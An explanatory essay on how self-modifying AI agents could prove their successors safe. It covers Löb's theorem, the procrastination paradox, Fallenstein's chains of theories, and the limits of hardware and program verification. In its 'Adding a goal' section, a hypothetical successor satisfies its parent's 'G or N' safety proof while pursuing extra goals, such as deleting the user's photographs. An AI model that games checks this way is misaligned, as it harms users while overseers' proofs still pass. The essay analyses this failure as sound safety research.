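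The parent's proof contains nothing about how the suggester works. The suggester could be a neural network that nobody understands, or a program that guesses at random. At worst, a faulty suggester will offer bad proofs, the verifier will reject them, and the registers will stay at 0, which gives the null outcome.

Checking proposals lets a builder profit from an unreliable suggester. Suppose a suggester gets the pair right half the time, and attaches a valid proof whenever it does. If the program wrote its first proposal without checking it, the builder would lose $490 on average. If the program checks that proposal and halts when the check fails, the builder gains $10 on average. Even a suggester that picks pairs at random from the numbers 0 to 255 would be worth running. Each proposal has only 2 chances in 65,536 of being right, since 2 and 6 can come in either order. With a verifier,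 1,000 proposals have about a 3% chance of including a correct pair, which is worth about 60 cents to the builder on average. Without a verifier, the first proposal would almost certainly lose the builder $1,000.

A better suggester fills the registers sooner and more often, so most of a successor's intelligence can go into the suggester. The proof of safety depends on the verifier, which is much smaller. The parent can also replace the suggester with a cleverer one without proving anything about how the new one works. Weaver mentions the option of restricting which parts of its source code a self-modifying machine may rewrite. A builder could use such a restriction to keep the verifier fixed while the machine continues to improve its suggester, though the machine could then never improve its standards of proof.

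The Gödel machine divides the work in a similar way. Its proof techniques propose the steps of a proof, and a small set of instructions ensures that every line is valid. Schmidhuber lets the machine rewrite those instructions too, if it first proves that the change would be useful.

The protection depends on the suggester having no other way to affect the outcome. If a fault in the suggester could overwrite the verifier's memory, or write to the registers directly, the code premise would be false. The parent therefore still has to prove that the rest of the program confines the suggester. This is much easier than proving that its suggestions are good. A builder could, for instance, run the suggester on a processor that has no connection to the registers.

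The protection also relies on monotonicity. A valid proof, unlike a favourable probability estimate, remains valid however the suggester chose it.

### Adding a goal

The conclusion "G or N" allows a successor to pursue aims that its parent never had. Suppose the successor's verifier requires a proof that an action achieves both G and an additional goal B, which is that the computer's disk holds a receipt for $500 paid to a stranger. Adding one line to a proof of "G and B" gives a proof of G, so the code premise is still true and the parent's derivation still goes through. The successor finds 2 and 6 almost at once, but leaves the registers at 0 until the receipt appears. The parent's proof is still valid, because the successor either achieves G or does nothing.

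B can be anything. If B is the statement that the numbers in the registers add to 9, no action can achieve both goals, so the successor never acts, but it still passes. Each successor in a chain might add another goal, and every one would still have a valid proof. Suppose the first successor is certain to act, and each added goal halves the chance that the next one ever will. After ten more generations, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and a job worth $20 is worth about two cents on average.

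The result could be worse than inactivity, because B could also be something that the successor brings about, such as deleting all the photographs on the disk. A single action that deletes them and writes 2 and 6 achieves G, because G concerns only the registers. When agents act on proofs of "G or N", the definition of N matters just as much. If N means only that both registers hold 0, a successor can delete the photographs, leave the registers alone, and still have a valid proof that it has met the criterion. To prevent this, N would have to describe everything that the builder wants left alone. That may be practical for the contents of a disk, but "harmless" is much harder to define for a robot or a program with access to the internet.

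The Gödel machine is better protected against some of these additions, because it compares a rewrite with searching further. People often asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could switch to a bogus utility function that promised huge rewards for nothing. He answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove the switch useful according to its present utility function. The same test would rule out a successor that waits for a stranger's $500, if the searcher would soon find one that doesn't.

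But the test can't detect a loss that the utility function leaves out. In the earlier example, the machine could earn $19 by switching at once and $16.90 by waiting. If the new code also deleted the photographs, and the utility function gave them no value, those figures wouldn't change and the machine would still switch. The comparison is also much harder to prove than "G or N". The parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument has to prove one property of one program, while the Gödel machine has to prove that a program is better than anything it would otherwise find.

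### The soundness premise

The parent can establish the code premise and the inaction premise by reading the successor's program, but the soundness premise is so far only an assumption.

In the register task, the parent can avoid the assumption by building a successor that uses exact arithmetic, rather than proofs, to test each pair before writing it. But a successor can't test a new planning routine this way in every situation it will meet, so the parent has to rely on the successor's reasoning about the routine.

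Weaver describes another way around the problem: forbid the second machine to act, and use it as a theorem-proving assistant. In the register task, the assistant would give the parent the numbers 2 and 6 with a proof, and the parent would check the proof and write the numbers itself. The parent then has the theorem itself as well as the knowledge that it was proved, so it doesn't need to assume that the assistant is sound. But the parent has to approve every action in advance, so the assistant is no longer a successor in the sense that matters for self-modification.

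A parent needs the soundness premise if its successor will act by itself on its own proofs. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own soundness, so if both agents use the same formal system, the parent cannot prove the premise in that system, even though it already acts on what the system proves. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that full certification of a successor is impossible, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a model based on formal logic to study an agent that treats its future self as part of its environment. With the obvious approaches, the agent either reasons incorrectly and can put off an important task forever, or cannot justify even rewrites that are plainly safe.

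## Why can an agent not simply trust a successor that uses the same logic?

Suppose the parent and the successor in the register task use the same formal system T. The parent's argument then lacks only its soundness premise, and by Löb's theorem, a consistent T can't prove that premise.

### Löb's theorem

As before, □φ means "T has a proof of φ". The sentence □φ → φ, "if T has a proof of φ, then φ", is the soundness schema applied to one statement φ. As Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, recounts, Leon Henkin had asked what could be said about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb answered with this theorem in 1955:

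*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

Löb's theorem holds for any system T that includes Peano arithmetic and whose proofs can be checked mechanically. By this theorem, T can prove "if T has a proof of φ, then φ" only if T can prove φ itself. For example, T proves that 2 × 6 = 12, so it also proves "if T has a proof that 2 × 6 = 12, then 2 × 6 = 12", which adds nothing. But if T could prove "if T has a proof that 3 × 5 = 12, then 3 × 5 = 12", it would also prove that 3 × 5 = 12. Since T already proves that 3 × 5 ≠ 12, it would be inconsistent.

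The proof of the theorem uses three facts about provability:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite list, and T can carry out the check of that list in arithmetic.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). If you have a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ, you can put one after the other and add a last line, χ.
- **Introspection:** T proves □φ → □□φ. The reasoning behind necessitation is simple enough for T to go through it.

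It also uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's coding lets us write a sentence ψ that T can prove equivalent to "if T has a proof of ψ, then φ". If φ is "3 × 5 = 12", then ψ amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then 3 × 5 = 12".

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). This is how we chose ψ.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Line 2 gives ψ → (□ψ → φ), and necessitation adds that T has a proof of it.
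4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). By distribution, anyone with a proof of ψ could extend it to a proof of □ψ → φ.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This applies distribution again, to the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □ψ → □□ψ. This is introspection.
7. □ψ → □φ. Lines 5 and 6 together show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ.
8. □ψ → φ. Line 1 takes us from "there is a proof of φ" to φ itself. This is the only use of the assumption.
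9. ψ. By line 2, line 8 is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ.
10. □ψ. This is necessitation, applied to line 9.
11. φ. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

The proof works for every φ, so a system that proved its whole soundness schema would prove every statement, including contradictions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is a contradiction. "If T has a proof of a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" means that T is consistent, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

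### The Löbian obstacle

The soundness premise covers every pair the successor might write, including 3 and 5. The parent knows that 3 × 5 is not 12, so for this pair it would have to prove that T contains no proof of "3 × 5 = 12". An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving this would amount to proving T consistent. The parent therefore can't rule out, in T, that its successor will find a valid proof that 3 and 5 are correct, write them, and lose $1,000. This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even though anyone can check the multiplication in their head.

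The parent could approve any particular proof. As a commenter explains in the online discussion *AI reflection problem*, T can prove "if this text is a proof of P, then P" for each text and each statement P. If the text is a valid proof, T proves P. If it isn't, T can prove that it isn't, which makes the conditional trivially true. But the parent has to decide whether to build the successor before any of those proofs exist, so it needs one theorem that covers them all.

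The same discussion considers a suggestion from Wei Dai, that the parent should prove only that its successor's system has the same theorems as its own. This is trivial if the two systems are identical. A commenter objected that the parent would then be choosing actions that are good on the assumption that its own system is consistent. It could copy its theorem prover into the successor, but it couldn't justify copying the rule that lets it act on that assumption. (An agent might also have a separate, more lenient rule for changes to its own code, but that raises the question of how it should treat machines it builds elsewhere.)

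### Chains of weaker systems

Designers who believe that T is sound could add its soundness schema to T as new axioms. This is safe if they are right, but it creates a stronger system, T+1. The new axioms cover only proofs in T, not proofs that use the new axioms themselves. An agent that uses T+1 can therefore trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T+1.

A parent's system can prove that a successor's system is sound only if the successor's system is strictly weaker. Given such a proof, the parent can prove everything the successor can, because whenever the successor's system has a proof of φ, the parent's system can verify that proof and infer φ. The parent can also prove that the successor's system is consistent, which the successor cannot.

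An agent that starts with PA+3, where PA is Peano arithmetic, can build a successor that uses PA+2, which can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses PA. The next successor would have to use a system weaker than PA.

Starting from a much stronger theory lengthens the chain of successors but still leaves it finite. Let PA+ω be the system that has all the axioms of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on. An agent with PA+ω can trust a successor with PA+n for any n, however large, but it has to choose some n, which then falls by at least one in each generation. PA+(ω+1) adds the soundness of PA+ω, which gains one generation before the choice. PA+ω·2 allows two such choices along the chain. Logicians label these systems with ordinals, numbers that continue beyond the whole numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, however high it starts.

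A practical builder might accept this, since starting at PA plus a trillion would allow a trillion rewrites, a thousand times the billion Fallenstein had in mind. But each rewrite would lower that number by one, even if it only replaced a slow sorting routine with a faster one that needed the same kind of trust. The last agents in the sequence, which would be the most capable, would also have the weakest logic.

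### The button that nobody presses

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which proves that the next is sound. According to Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, these systems are consistent but prove falsehoods. A simpler example of such a system is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is the extended system, but it proves that Peano arithmetic contains a proof of a contradiction, when no such proof exists.

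No cleverer construction can avoid this problem. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which says that if every theory in an infinite sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models. A model is a collection of objects that makes the axioms true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). Each theory therefore has at least one axiom that is false if the ordinary numbers are the only numbers.

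The falsehood has practical consequences if a task has no deadline. Imagine one agent for each day, for ever, and the goal that somebody presses a certain button at least once. The agent on day n uses the system Tₙ. It looks for a proof that some later agent will press the button. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses. On day 0 the agent can reason as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it alone.
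2. If it leaves the button alone, it will have found a proof in T₁ that a later agent presses.
3. T₁ is sound, so in that case a later agent does press.
4. Either way, some agent after me presses the button.

T₀ proves all of this, because T₀ proves that T₁ is sound. The agent on day 0 therefore leaves the button alone. On day 1 the agent finds the same proof about day 2 and also leaves the button alone. This repeats every day, so no agent ever presses the button, even though every agent proves that somebody will.

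This is the procrastination paradox. A comment under the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* likens it to a recursive definition without a base case. The post derives a similar failure for agents that reason with probabilities. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, the strongest ways of giving an agent trust in its successors make the agent inconsistent, while weaker ones can let it procrastinate indefinitely.

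Some commenters under the post on reflective oracles doubted that the paradox matters. If there are only thirty days, the agent on the last day can't prove that a later agent will press the button, so it presses the button itself. One commenter thought it unreasonable to require correct answers in infinite decision problems, since so many reasoning systems fail on them and infinite situations seem so unlikely. Others considered making the payoff shrink towards nothing as the days go by, which may make it possible to prove that the agents act well. But a commenter asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. This fix excludes the preferences of anyone who answers no.

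One reason to take the paradox seriously is that a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button on some particular day. A formal system that misses this fails to capture a piece of ordinary reasoning, and we would want it to capture that reasoning before we relied on it elsewhere. A deadline also doesn't make an unsound system sound. The agent would still prove false theorems, and it would act on them because it can't tell them from true ones.

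### Trusting a successor to be consistent

Fallenstein's note describes an endless chain, developed with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013, in which every system is sound. Each system proves only that the next is consistent. The construction uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than Peano arithmetic. The system Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one further axiom:

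*If n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.*

Tₙ can prove whether its own number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, no n encodes one, and each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that no n encodes one, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent. If it could, a Löbian argument would make T₀ inconsistent.

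Fallenstein proves that T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. If ZFC were inconsistent, some smallest number n would code a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ would then add nothing, so Tₙ would be equivalent to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ would add only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all these systems are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent". If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could prove this and therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem ZFC would be inconsistent. The consistency of T₀ implies that of every later system in the chain, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

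An agent only needs to know that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent to trust it about goals such as "do not destroy the world". If the world is computable and is destroyed at some time, Peano arithmetic can prove this through a finite calculation of what happens up to then. Tₙ₊₁ includes Peano arithmetic, so it would contradict itself if it also proved that the world is never destroyed. Logicians call such statements Π₁, meaning that a finite calculation can refute them if they are false.

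No finite calculation could refute "Somebody will press the button", so the agent on day n has no reason to trust a later agent's proof of it. The drawback of this solution is that agents can't delegate a goal of bringing something about at some unspecified time. They can still delegate "press the button within thirty days", which a finite calculation can settle.

Each system in this chain is still strictly weaker than the one before. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on they all have the same strength as measured by ordinals, so this chain never runs out of strength, unlike the one that started from PA+3.

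### Safety for κ steps

A second solution, which Fallenstein devised and called parametric polymorphism, uses the same system for every agent. It adds to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa), which stands for some whole number that the axioms don't specify. In place of the soundness schema, the system has a weaker one:

*If κ is greater than 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.*

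Let φ(κ) be "the world is safe for the next κ steps". A parent is considering a successor that will take over in one step and act only if it proves that the world will be safe for κ steps from then on. If κ is greater than 0, the parent can infer from the new schema that the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. The parent can check the first step itself, which gives the κ steps of safety it has to prove. If κ is 0, the parent has nothing to prove. The successor can then use the same argument to build its own successor, with no loss of strength.

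The system is sound for every value of κ. When κ is 0, the extra axioms are trivially true, so every theorem is true for 0. That makes the extra axioms true when κ is 1, so every theorem is true for 1, and so on by induction. Löb's theorem causes no trouble because a proof about κ yields only a conclusion about κ − 1.

However, the agent can never prove that κ is at least 1. If it could, it could apply the schema to a contradiction and conclude that its own system is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The agent can therefore prove that its successors will keep the world safe for κ steps, but it can't use this argument to prove that they will keep it safe for even one step. We can see from outside the system that the theorem holds for every value of κ, but the agent can't.

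*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that parametric polymorphism and the chain based on consistency both avoid the procrastination paradox. If the agents' goal is to press the button within κ steps, an agent can't prove that it is safe to leave the button to another agent, because κ might be 0, so it presses at once. But it would also press at once when it could do a better job by waiting ten steps, because it couldn't prove that ten steps from now would be soon enough.

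### Hibbard's finite universe

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argues that an agent need not face the obstacle at all, because it comes from infinite sets, which an agent in a finite universe can do without. He infers from a physical limit on the universe's information capacity that the universe can have at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ different states over the next trillion years. He puts the number of time steps in that period at about 5 × 10⁶¹. Any statement about a successor and its surroundings then concerns finitely many things.

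In a theory with finitely many objects, you can replace "for all" with a list. Hibbard's example has only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with a table for adding and multiplying them. "For every x, x × 0 = 0" becomes "0 × 0 = 0, and 1 × 0 = 0, and 2 × 0 = 0", and you can look up each part. You can check every statement this way, so the theory proves or disproves each one and never contradicts itself. It also has no sentence that means "this theory is consistent", because that sentence would have to cover all proofs, and finitely many numbers can encode only finitely many proofs. Hibbard found no analogue of Gödel's theorems for such theories.

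Hibbard concedes that an agent with limited resources couldn't work through lists of this size. It would have to look for proofs instead, and it might fail to find many of them and have no procedure that settles every question. He regards these as ordinary limits on memory and speed, different from the difficulties that Gödel discovered.

The parent has to know that the successor's theorems are true of the registers as well as consistent. Arithmetic in eight bits is also a theory with finitely many numbers, and it proves that 130 + 134 = 8. A successor that relied on it would never contradict itself but could still lose $1,000.

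To trust its successor, the parent tries to prove that every proof the successor might find has a true conclusion. Hibbard points out that an agent can produce a proof without holding all of it in memory, so it can prove some statements whose proofs are too long to have a code number. The parent can't refer to those proofs in its theory. Hibbard's reply therefore avoids Löb's theorem only by giving up the general statement that the parent was trying to prove.

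Limited resources alone don't avoid the problem, either. Ahrenbach describes Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which applies to proofs of limited length. The theorem affects any bounded agent that reasons in ordinary arithmetic, but it doesn't refute Hibbard, because it belongs to a theory with infinitely many numbers. Critch used it to show how programs that read one another's code can cooperate.

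### A top level that never changes

A commenter on *AI reflection problem* asked why a machine should be able to rewrite all of itself, and proposed a design with two parts. The object program, O, acts in the world. The meta-program, M, never changes itself. It has a utility function and prior beliefs, and works slowly through all possible proofs. M replaces O with any program it proves has a higher expected utility, and stops when it proves that the current O is optimal.

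The commenter thought this would sacrifice little speed. If a machine that could rewrite everything needed a century to find its first improvement, M could spend the same century finding an O that modifies itself. M would also find many easy improvements to O without running into Löb's theorem. This is plausible for changes such as a faster sorting routine.

But M's standards of proof could never improve, as with a fixed verifier. The Löbian obstacle also comes back if the new O bases its own decisions on proofs, so the design works best when M does the judging. The obvious way for M to show that a proof-based O will do well is to prove that O's proof system is sound, and this would require O's system to be weaker than M's.

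The commenter also pointed out that the design treats programs as if they existed outside the universe, so O might accidentally destroy the hardware that M runs on, say while mining for materials. Another participant asked whether any solution to this would force M to consider how O might modify it. M would then have to reason about itself after all, and the design's proposer agreed that nobody knew how to handle such questions.

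### Logics of belief without Löb's theorem

Ahrenbach instead changes the rules by which an agent reasons about its own knowledge and beliefs. Philosophers and game theorists often use logics in which Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". In the usual systems, K satisfies necessitation, distribution and introspection, as □ does, and also the truth axiom, Kφ → φ. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem then applies to K. Since the agent knows every instance of the truth axiom, the theorem implies that it knows every statement, including false ones.

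Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop introspection, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. Beliefs must be consistent, and an agent may believe φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from these axioms, and calls the result "Löb-safe". A second version uses a weaker condition on belief.

In Peano arithmetic, introspection is a theorem about how proof checking works, so an agent cannot drop it and keep the rest of the system. Without it, an agent would sometimes have a proof and be unable to conclude that it had one, which is a serious loss for an agent that reasons about code.

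Dropping introspection also isn't enough, because Ahrenbach keeps both the truth axiom and necessitation for knowledge. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D", so that D ↔ ¬KD. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic logic must handle sentences of this kind. But a contradiction follows in five steps:

1. KD → D, by the truth axiom.
2. D → ¬KD, by the choice of D.
3. ¬KD. By lines 1 and 2, if the agent knew D, it would not know D, so it doesn't know D.
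4. D, because line 3 is what D asserts.
5. KD, by necessitation from line 4. This contradicts line 3.

None of the five steps uses introspection. Ahrenbach's proofs of safety cover the axioms without sentences such as D, and adding D makes the logic of knowledge inconsistent. To avoid this, the agent must give up self-reference, the truth axiom or necessitation. This particular contradiction doesn't arise for belief, because the logic doesn't assume that the agent's beliefs are true. But then a parent can't reason from "my successor believes that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", which is the step it needed.

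*Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a related limit. A truthful machine that can do arithmetic and reflect on itself cannot know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that such a machine can know that it is truthful and has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. A self-modifying agent can't meet that condition, because it has to read its own code to rewrite it.

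## What does a proof about code leave unproved?

Suppose the parent found an acceptable way to get its soundness premise. It could then prove that a certain program never writes a wrong pair. But a program is a text, and the builder's $1,000 depends on what happens inside a physical computer. To apply the theorem to the computer, the builder has to assume several things that the proof doesn't establish.

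### From the specification to the chip

| Step | What the builder assumes | What could go wrong in the register task |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formal statement captures what the builder wants | The statement covers only the moment when the program halts, and another program clears a register a second later |
| Source code | The proof uses the real rules of the programming language | The proof treats numbers as unlimited, but the language rolls them over after 255 |
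| Compiler | The machine instructions do what the source code requires | The compiler moves the write instruction ahead of the check |
| Starting state | The computer starts as the proof describes | One register starts at 7, so the builder loses $1,000 even if the program never acts |
| Processor | Each instruction does what the manual describes | The multiply instruction returns 12 for 3 × 5 |
| Physical device | Nothing disturbs the stored values | One bit flips and turns a 6 into a 7 |
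| Proof checker | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through the line that turns 264 into 8 |

A real example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel controls a computer's hardware and keeps programs out of one another's memory. seL4's developers have a machine-checked proof that its C code meets a formal specification, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind that proof.

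The seL4 developers warn in their description of the proofs that users may expect behaviour that no proved property covers. They also haven't proved every property for every type of processor.

For some processors, users no longer have to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C code. They have to trust the tool instead, and the developers concede that two of the programs it relies on give less assurance than the proof assistant they used for the C code.

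The seL4 developers assume that about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of boot code have put the machine into a consistent initial state. In *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, a participant explains that much of the boot code goes through the verification tools without anyone proving anything about it. A user who knows only that the code went through the tools could easily overestimate how much has been proved about it.

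The developers assume that the hardware follows its specification, that nobody has tampered with it, and that it runs within its operating conditions. They also assume that only the processor and its memory-management unit write to memory directly. Many other devices, such as network cards, can also do so, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. An unconfined suggester would pose the same danger in the register task.

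The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the developers' model of the hardware, which they know is incomplete. The model leaves out timing, for example, so an attacker might still learn something about a password from how long the computer takes to check it.

The developers don't regard these assumptions as defects. Someone who wants to trust the kernel can examine a short list instead of many thousands of lines of code, and further proofs could shorten the list. Other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct. But some assumption about the physical world will always remain. The developers give the example of a cosmic ray that changes a value in memory.

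The human team also assumes that its logic is consistent and that its proof checker handled this proof correctly. It finds both assumptions very plausible, which is enough for humans. The parent in the register task is in a harder position because it wants to derive its successor's reliability as a theorem, but it can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

The checker is easier to deal with. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, considered whether verifying the verifier leads to an infinite regress. He answered that the verifier is a single program, so people can spend a long time examining it, and that they can also use it to check a proof of its own correctness. He admitted the second method isn't conclusive, but thought a bug was unlikely to take exactly the form that would make a verifier wrongly approve itself.

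### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no amount of further work can close the gap. In *Program verification*, he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. People can prove things about algorithms, he held, but they can't prove how a program will perform, even in theory. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, sets out the reasoning, which amounts to this:

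1. Proof can give certainty about abstract things.
2. A computer running a program is a physical system of causes and effects.
3. We can know how such a system will behave only from experience, which always leaves some uncertainty.
4. So a proof can't guarantee how a running program will behave.

One of Fetzer's targets was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise quoted this remark in his column, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that Hoare's sentence included the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" has two meanings. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings of a real computer, Fetzer's argument applies to him. If he meant a mathematical model of those surroundings, the deduction is possible, but its usefulness depends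 on how accurate the model is.

Defenders of verification mostly answered that they had never wanted mathematical certainty about physical objects. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young compared their work to a physical science that aims to predict very accurately what programs will do. A physical logic gate doesn't always behave like the corresponding mathematical function, but they thought the difference too small to matter. They argued that if it did matter, the same objection would rule out any useful mathematical model of reality, including those used in physics.

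Barwise made the reply more precise. A theorem in applied mathematics is true of a model, and it holds in the world if the model fits closely enough. Nobody can prove that the model fits, whether it describes a computer or the solar system, so Fetzer had found a limit on all applied mathematics. Computers are a favourable case because people designed them and know how their parts work. Barwise thought it far harder to model a computer's users and surroundings, which people seldom analyse in this way.

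In a newsgroup post, Fetzer later denied that he had ever opposed verification in this modest sense and said he had consistently accepted it as a branch of applied mathematics. That leaves the two sides little to disagree about except how much verifiers had promised. Paulson (2025) says in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing completely. Some people came close to saying this, including McCarthy, who wrote in a draft rejecting Fetzer's conclusions that the goal of verification is to eliminate the need to test a program on cases. But he also listed five ways a verified program can fail, including a faulty machine and a specification that doesn't describe what the customer wanted.

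The seL4 team still tests its kernel. Gerwin Klein, a team member, told Paulson that they test performance, whether the kernel works with other software, configurations without a proof, and the parts they assume to be correct. They also test verified code to confirm that its specification is what they intended. Paulson adds that other researchers found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a largely verified C compiler, and infers that bugs don't turn up in verified code. Two projects are weak evidence for such a general claim, but you would expect this pattern if the proofs work and the assumptions are the weak point.

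Testing can't replace the proofs, either, because a program that passes its tests can still fail on an input nobody tried. A driver who has tried out a car for an hour can guess how it will handle a steep hill. But a car that behaved like a computer, in Paulson's comparison, might drive beautifully and then explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Fetzer's argument implies a limit on how confident a proof can make a self-modifying agent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some physical assumption fails and the registers end up with a wrong pair, that risk remains even if the proof is perfect. In the register task, the risk costs the builder about 10 cents on average, which is negligible, but it would be far too high for an agent that needs a failure rate of 1 in 100 billion.

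### Proofs about a processor

A builder can replace some assumptions about hardware with further proofs. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel did this for the execution cluster of a commercial processor. The cluster carries out the data computations for more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small operations that the chip breaks a program's instructions into.

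Intel's engineers normally check a design by coverage-driven testing. They list all the interesting situations they can think of and feed random inputs to a simulated design until they have reached most of them. This finds many bugs but can't come close to trying every input. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. Simulation is also slow. A simulation of the full chip runs at only two or three cycles per second, while the finished chip runs at 2.66 billion. All the simulation that a large server farm does before manufacture equals at most a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

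For the execution cluster, the team used symbolic simulation, in which a wire can carry a variable instead of a 0 or a 1. If you feed the variables a and b into an AND gate, the output is the expression "a and b", and one run covers all four combinations of 0 and 1. With sixteen variables, one run of an eight-bit adder covers all 65,536 pairs of inputs. The team then compared the expressions with a formal specification of each microinstruction.

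This works less well for control logic, where circuits feed back into one another over many cycles. For that logic, the engineers wrote an invariant with about 800 parts. An invariant is a condition that holds when the circuit starts and that every cycle preserves, so by induction it always holds.

The project took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working on it at a time. Kaivola and colleagues say the team was about as large as a typical testing team for such a cluster, or slightly larger. The team kept simple tests for the early design and some stress tests, but dropped coverage-driven testing entirely. Three bugs in the cluster reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other cluster of the design, and the company had to fix them before the chip went into production.

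Tests on the simulated full chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. Of the five, two were in logic that the team hadn't finished verifying in time, and the other three came from incorrect specifications, not faulty proofs. In one case, the engineers had meant to change a feature from an earlier processor, but both the design and the specification still contained the old version. Because the two matched, a proof couldn't reveal the mistake.

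The team also had to make assumptions about signals that reach the cluster from the rest of the chip. They turned each assumption into an automatic check and ran the checks during simulations of the full chip, which showed that many of the assumptions needed correction. A self-modifying agent could similarly prove what its successor will do under certain conditions and then monitor whether those conditions hold.

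Later work at Intel shows how much a correct proof can leave out. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive formal verification had been standard for the execution engines of virtually all Intel Core processors for two decades. Yet Bar Kama and Kaivola found previously unknown potential data leaks in the execution cluster by using symbolic simulation in a new way. A circuit can return the right answer for every input and still leave traces of one program's data where another program can find them. A proof can rule out such leaks only if its specification forbids them.

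### Measured faults in memory

Intel's proofs are about a chip's design. An individual chip can still have a manufacturing defect or wear out, and a cosmic ray can flip one of its bits. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), by Bianca Schroeder, Eduardo Pinheiro and Wolf-Dietrich Weber, measured how often memory failed in Google's servers over two and a half years. In a given year, more than 8% of memory modules had at least one error that the hardware could correct, and about 1.3% of machines had one that it couldn't.

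If an agent on such a machine makes a billion changes to itself in a year, a 1.3% chance of an uncorrectable error works out at 1.3 in 100 billion per change. Even if all the agent's reasoning is perfect, that exceeds the failure rate Fallenstein thought an agent could tolerate. The comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because a computer that detects an uncorrectable error usually stops, and in the register task, stopping before the program has written anything gives the null outcome. The dangerous errors are the undetected ones, which are hard to count because nothing records them.

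Engineers reduce the risk by repeating the work. If two computers check each proof and the program acts only when both accept it, a single faulty computer can't cause a wrong action. If each computer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly accepting a given proof, the chance that both do so is one in a trillion. But Schroeder and colleagues found that most memory errors came from lasting hardware defects rather than passing disturbances, so checking a proof twice on the same computer would help much less.

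An agent could therefore prove "if at most one computer fails, the pair will be correct", but it would have to estimate how often both fail together. Fallenstein had in mind using proof and probability together in this way. McCarthy was less worried about faulty machines, and remarked that we would be much better off if they were the usual reason programs fail.

### The agent's own transistors

An agent that can replace the processor it runs on can't treat that processor as fixed. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft on tiling agents therefore includes a naturalistic principle, which holds that an agent should reason about itself as part of its environment. The agent's transistors are physical objects like any others, so it changes its environment when it changes its own code.

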